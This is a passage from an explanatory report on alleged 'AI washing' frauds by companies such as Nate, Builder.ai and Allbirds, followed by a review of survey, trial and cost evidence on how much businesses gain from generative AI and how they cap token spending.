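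The case over Nate, a shopping app, is more serious but unproven. The app promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this without human help except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". They say that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the figures that would have shown this.

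If the allegations are true, a demonstration would not have exposed the problem, because the customer still received the shoes. Saniger is even accused of prioritizing investors' orders so that they would go smoothly, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), an overview by a law firm that defends companies in such cases. The difference lay in the cost of growth, since software can handle a million more orders cheaply, while a call centre needs more staff.

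Nate raised more than $42 million and collapsed in 2023, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty to criminal charges, and in June 2026 his case was heading towards trial, with a conference set for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel expects a verdict to clarify how far liability for AI claims extends, because companies settled the earlier cases.

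In an earlier case, the SEC alleged that Kubient, an advertising company, told IPO investors that its AI had analysed hundreds of millions of rows of data and stopped far more advertising fraud than competing products, when it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to a related criminal charge and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

DoNotPay had a working product, a chatbot it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", but too little evidence for its claims. The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and hired no lawyers to check its work. It also alleged that DoNotPay made a false or misleading claim that it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, according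 to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC made the order final in early 2025.

The FTC (2025) alleged that Air AI, which sold to entrepreneurs and small businesses, advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer-service staff and falsely promised large earnings. In a 2026 settlement, the FTC banned the company from marketing business opportunities. The court order included an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount, CFO Dive reported. *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* (Gordon and Lawrence, 2026) describes another 2026 FTC settlement, with Cox Media Group, which wanted its advertising customers to believe it could target people based on their conversations.

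These cases cannot show how common AI washing is, because regulators choose which companies to pursue. The payments suggest that customers may not get their money back.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London start-up, said its AI assistant Natasha made ordering an app almost as easy as ordering a pizza. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 it announced that it was insolvent, after a lender seized $37 million from its accounts.

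The first dispute is about Builder.ai's sales. According to press reports, the company told lenders to expect revenue of $220 million for 2024 and later cut the figure to about $55 million. Bloomberg also reported, citing documents and people familiar with the matter, that Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe had billed each other similar amounts for several years. If neither company needed the other's services, the billing would have inflated both companies' sales without bringing in cash, as the telecom carriers' capacity swaps did. VerSe denied the report and said the services were real.

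The second dispute is about whether Builder.ai's AI was real. After the collapse, a story spread online that Natasha was 700 Indian engineers pretending to be a chatbot. Former employees told Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, that this was false. By their account, Builder.ai openly used human developers to build customers' apps, while a smaller team developed AI tools using other companies' language models.

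The employees' account is more plausible, since hundreds of people could not write code as fast as a language model. The company may still have exaggerated its use of AI. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that human engineers did most of the work that the company, then called Engineer.ai, attributed to AI. But the missing revenue and the lender's action explain the collapse better than the story about fake AI does.

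### Allbirds and other new names

Some companies used AI to attract investors before they had anything to sell. Allbirds, a maker of wool shoes, was worth about $4 billion in 2021. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its shoe business and brand for $39 million. On 15 April, days before it was due to close down, it announced it would rent out computing power for AI under the name NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026).

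Fortune (2026) noted that Allbirds had no experience of AI or data centres. The company expected $50 million from an unnamed investor, which analysts at William Blair called "a drop in the bucket" for this business, according to Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026). Yet its market value rose from $22 million to $148 million. The analysts attributed the jump partly to the small number of shares available for trading. Individual investors bought only $5.2 million worth of shares that day.

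The shares lost most of the gain within weeks. In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, doubled its financing to $100 million and hired the former head of Denmark's AI supercomputing centre. Constantin (2026) reported in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* that the shares briefly rose by more than 50%, although Smartbird still had no customers or infrastructure.

Shares in Myseum, a social-media company with $550 in annual revenue, rose 129% after it became Myseum.AI. Such jumps seem unusual. In *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, Lamont counted 33 AI-related name changes on major American exchanges from 2023 to April 2026, including 17 in 2025. He knew of no spectacular gains caused by the other name changes he listed. Investors therefore appear to have been choosier than in 1998 and 1999, when dot-com names raised share prices by an average of 74%, although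 Lamont did not measure the average effect of AI names.

Lamont, a portfolio manager, considers name changes a minor sign of a bubble. The companies are tiny, and shares in tiny companies often move strangely. But he thinks the name changes show what kinds of shares investors like, which may be relevant to larger companies such as Nvidia.

### Promising ahead of the product

Honest sellers also have reasons to promise more than their product can do today. A large company may take a year to choose a product, connect it and train its staff, and the seller may replace the model several times in that time. Suppose a product completes 60% of a buyer's tasks now, and a new model every four months removes a quarter of the remaining failures. After a year, it would complete about 83%. A seller who mentioned only the 60% would describe a version the customer would hardly use, and might lose the sale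 to a competitor who described next year's.

Early customers can also benefit, because much of their preparation, such as organising data and writing tests, remains useful when the model changes. A company that waits for a finished product starts this work later.

Better models fix only some failures, which weakens the argument. If half of the failures in the example happen because the buyer's records lack the necessary information, the product will complete only about 72% of tasks after a year. Both the seller and the buyer may be unaware of this before the pilot.

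A forecast also needs some basis. The start-up GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people while projecting revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). It built a marketplace for AI models and told investors in October 2021 that a test version had 23 models, according to the SEC's complaint. But the SEC alleged that the marketplace was never commercially viable and that the company's waiting list of customers did not exist. GenesisAI and its founder settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations, and the founder agreed to pay about $109,000.

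Sellers who believe their own forecasts can write them into the contract. They can charge per completed task, or let the customer cancel if the product hasn't reached an agreed success rate by a certain date. Either way, the seller loses revenue if the product doesn't improve as promised.

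## What companies have gained from generative AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and trials have shown that it can make some workers considerably faster. Yet in a large survey published in early 2026, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity at their company. These findings can all be true, because using AI doesn't always speed up work, and a company that works faster may not earn more.

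### How many companies use it

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American businesses with employees whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large companies use AI more. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share averaged 40.7% among companies with at least 250 employees over six surveys to early October.

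Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about AI use in any business function, the share jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026 an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This seems to have had little effect, since the share dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose again.

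Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them. The table also includes a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and an index from the corporate card provider Ramp, described in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

| Source and date | What it counts | Result |
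|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Businesses that used AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | Businesses that used AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Survey of workers, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| Survey of executives, November 2025 | Businesses that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's business customers that pay for AI | Over 50% |

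AI adoption rates depend on whether companies are weighted equally or by number of employees, because companies with at least 250 employees are only 0.9% of American companies but provide 56% of the jobs. A hypothetical economy might have 95 companies with 10 employees each and five with 500. If 19 of the small companies and four of the large ones use AI, 23% of companies use it, but those companies employ 63% of all workers. If 40% of the staff at those companies use it, only 25% of all workers do.

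Allen thinks differences in who was surveyed explain much of the gap. But weighting raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%, which leaves most of the gap to 78% unexplained. Executives may count minor uses that a business would leave off a Census form, and some may feel pressure to say they use AI. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know. The Census figure is the best available estimate of the share of ordinary businesses that use AI.

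Few of these surveys measure how much people use generative AI. In November 2025 only 12% of American workers had used it at work every day of the previous week. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, though this includes private use.

Figures for AI agents depend even more on definitions. Gartner put deployment at 17% of organisations in October 2026. But when Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT managers in mid-2025, 75% said they were piloting or deploying some kind of agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight. The 75% includes pilots, and many products are now called agents.

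Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. It made the same forecast in June 2025, before most of the models now on sale came out. Even if the forecast is right, some of the cancellations will be sensible decisions to stop weak projects early.

### Trials of particular tasks

The best-known evidence of a gain comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a business software company. An AI tool suggested replies during text chats, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting.

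Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by around 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The tool had learned from past conversations which replies tended to work, so it could pass good agents' habits on to new ones. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't.

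Support work suits AI unusually well because the same questions keep coming up and the company can count resolved issues. The tool also used a language model from before ChatGPT, so the 15% figure is not an estimate of what current models can do.

Programmers in a 2025 trial had a very different experience. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long they would take. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average.

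For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results were:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Actual result | 119 minutes |

The plausible range for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their code extremely well and worked to high standards, and many had never used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to other settings. The more lasting lesson is that a company cannot learn what it has gained by asking its staff, because developers who had just done the work believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had added nearly that much.

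METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that this time AI shortened tasks by 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and the true gain was probably larger.

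A trial of 2026 models avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot was small, covered one task, and compared two models rather than AI with no AI, but it shows how quickly measurements of a particular model can become outdated.

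Larger studies follow programmers in their normal jobs. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used data on tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Engineers who adopted coding agents completed about 24% more accepted code changes than they otherwise would have. Most already had an older AI assistant, so this gain came on top of any from that assistant. However, the engineers chose whether to use the agents, Microsoft sells one of the two agents studied, and the number of code changes is a poor measure of their value.

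### Results for whole companies

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for gains in official records of pay and hours. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly affect, such as teaching, accounting and software development, and linked the answers to those records.

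Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. But chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers may have spent the saved time on other tasks or worked more slowly, and employers may have kept part of the benefit. The study is strong evidence that early chatbots did not quickly change pay or hours, but it did not measure profits and it predates capable agents.

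For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the companies used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their number of employees. The rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases.

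The newest survey suggests some progress, though still not for most companies. In October 2026 Gartner asked 2,002 chief information officers about AI. *Enterprise AI Costs Cut Programs at 89% of Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 81% said AI had sped up decisions, but only 13% reported significant or transformative value. "Significant" is a matter of opinion, and the 13% would exclude companies with modest but worthwhile gains.

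National productivity figures cannot yet show how much companies have gained from generative AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. That would be a large addition to the 0.8% average annual growth in American output per hour from 2011 to 2018. But annual growth can easily change by a full percentage point for other reasons, so a real effect of half a point could take years to identify, especially if the productivity J-curve hides the early gains.

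Companies that develop AI may have gained the most from it. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Few other companies employ so many people who write code and know how to use the models.

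### The report that 95% got no return

The most quoted figure about company gains comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many news stories turned this into a claim that 95% of pilots had failed.

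The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They reported how far organisations had got with two kinds of product:

| | Considered it | Ran a pilot | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Products for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% figure comes from the second row and includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded. The success rate for general-purpose chatbots was four in five, though according to the report these mostly helped individual employees and did little for profits.

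A product counted as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. One with a small benefit or an unmeasured effect would count as a failure. The answers were personal impressions, which the METR trial showed can be badly wrong. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even if they had been a random sample, which they weren't, three successes would mean the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

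Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommended products that remember and learn from their users, so the project had some interest in concluding that existing products were inadequate. The report does support the narrower claim that in the first half of 2025, few of the organisations had a specialised AI product in routine use with an obvious effect. This claim is consistent with the executive surveys.

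Results from older models are of little help in predicting what a buyer can expect from the models of late 2026. A company whose pilot failed in 2024 because the model made too many mistakes should probably test a current model.

### Why gains on tasks shrink

A gain on one task affects only part of a company. If support agents are a tenth of the workforce and become 15% more productive, the company's overall gain is about 1.5%. If only half of them use the tool, the overall gain is less than 1%.

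Time saved can also overstate the benefit when people use AI for work they would not have done otherwise. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour, and doing it by hand would have taken two days. The researcher has saved two days only if the dashboard was worth two days' work. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. For the same reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation, treats its own estimates of engineers' time savings as an upper limit.

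Bottlenecks can also limit what companies gain from AI. For example, a team might write 10 code changes a week and have reviewers who can check 12. If AI doubles the number of changes to 20, the team can still release only 12 a week, so output rises by 20% and the review queue grows by 8 changes a week. To get the full gain, the company needs more reviewers, faster reviews or less thorough ones.

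In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked 802 developers over 28 months at a software company that put no limit on AI spending. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their accepted code changes within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Output rose by only about 12% at first, then kept growing as developers gained experience. The company reached its target in the tenth month, although AI's contribution was closer to 50% by the strictest comparison.

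The number of changes per reviewer also doubled. Automated tools soon checked more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The gain was barely visible in the company's older code, which is consistent with the METR trial and the experience of older factories that adopted industrial AI.

Evidence on quality is mixed. At this company, developers did not have to undo or repair more changes than before. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, cites data from the software firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs and failures all grew several times faster than output. Some bugs take months to appear, so a company that counts only accepted changes may record a benefit well before it finds the bugs.

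### When does a licence pay for itself?

A hypothetical purchase shows how much these losses matter. A company buys 1,000 AI licences at $30 a month each, or $360,000 a year, and spends $240,000 on training and setup. An hour of an employee's time is worth $60, and employees work 46 weeks a year.

**yearly value = active users × hours saved per week × 46 × $60 × share of saved time put to good use**

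Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Assumption | Value in the first year | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 employees save two hours a week | $5.52 million | $4.92 million |
| Only 400 employees use the product | $2.21 million | $1.61 million |
| Users spend one of the two hours checking its work | $1.10 million | $0.50 million |
| They put only half of the remaining time to good use | $0.55 million | −$0.05 million |

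The first row shows a ninefold return and the last row shows a small loss, although the product saves each user the same two hours before subtracting the time spent checking. None of the later assumptions is extreme. The hour still saved after checking is about what Danish workers reported.

In the last row, the company would break even with 435 active users instead of 400, or if each user saved 65 rather than 60 minutes a week after checking. Buying licences only for the 400 people who use the product would turn the loss into a gain of $168,000. With all 1,000 licences, the company would gain $192,000 in the second year, when it no longer has to pay for setup. But four undetected mistakes costing $50,000 each would cancel that gain.

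Coding agents cost more because companies usually pay for the tokens they use. Anthropic's documentation puts the average cost of its coding agent at $150 to $250 a month per developer, according to *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Suppose an engineer's hour is worth $100 and half of the saved time is put to good use. The agent would then have to save just over an hour a week to pay for itself at $200 a month, and nearly eight hours a week at $1,500 a month.

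The same article reports that the top 1% of Ramp's customers spend about $90,000 a year per employee on AI. On these assumptions, each employee would have to save 39 hours a week to justify this expense. The spending makes sense only if agents do valuable work the staff would never have done themselves.

### Cutting and expanding AI budgets

In early 2026 some technology companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 didn't use $250,000 worth of them, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Meta ranked its heaviest token users, and some employees had agents do hours of pointless research to climb the ranking.

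High bills soon led companies to limit their spending on AI. Uber spent its yearly budget for coding agents in four months. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, after a senior executive said the productivity gains were unclear compared with the cost (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). In October, Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 (Blake, 2026, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*). The lower limit still allows each engineer to spend more than $4,000 in a month of working days.

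An October survey by Cloudera, which sells data-management software, found that almost nine in ten large companies had cut or redesigned their AI programmes because of token costs. This figure may overstate the retreat from AI, because a company can redesign its programme by switching to a cheaper model and using it more. AT&T, for example, reduced the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending requests to cheaper models where possible.

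The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 companies in 2026 and concluded that the press had exaggerated the problem. Most of the companies had set spending limits, which varied widely. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 per employee a month, the payments company Stripe about $2,000, and a travel technology company anything from $200 to tens of thousands of dollars, depending on the job. Overall, companies were still increasing their spending. Extreme bills were rare, and the median Ramp customer spent $136 per employee in a year.

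More recent figures are mixed. The share of businesses using AI was still rising in the Census Bureau's November survey, and Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in the third quarter, but OpenAI's revenue then stalled. Spending limits may have contributed, but so may lower prices and customers moving to Anthropic. By October, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the share of Ramp's customers paying for its products.

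One of the three largest American airlines has gone further than capping each employee's spending on AI. If it expects a project to bring in $10 million, its finance department may approve a total budget of $1 million. The team decides how much of that to spend on tokens, so it has to weigh AI against everything else the money could buy.
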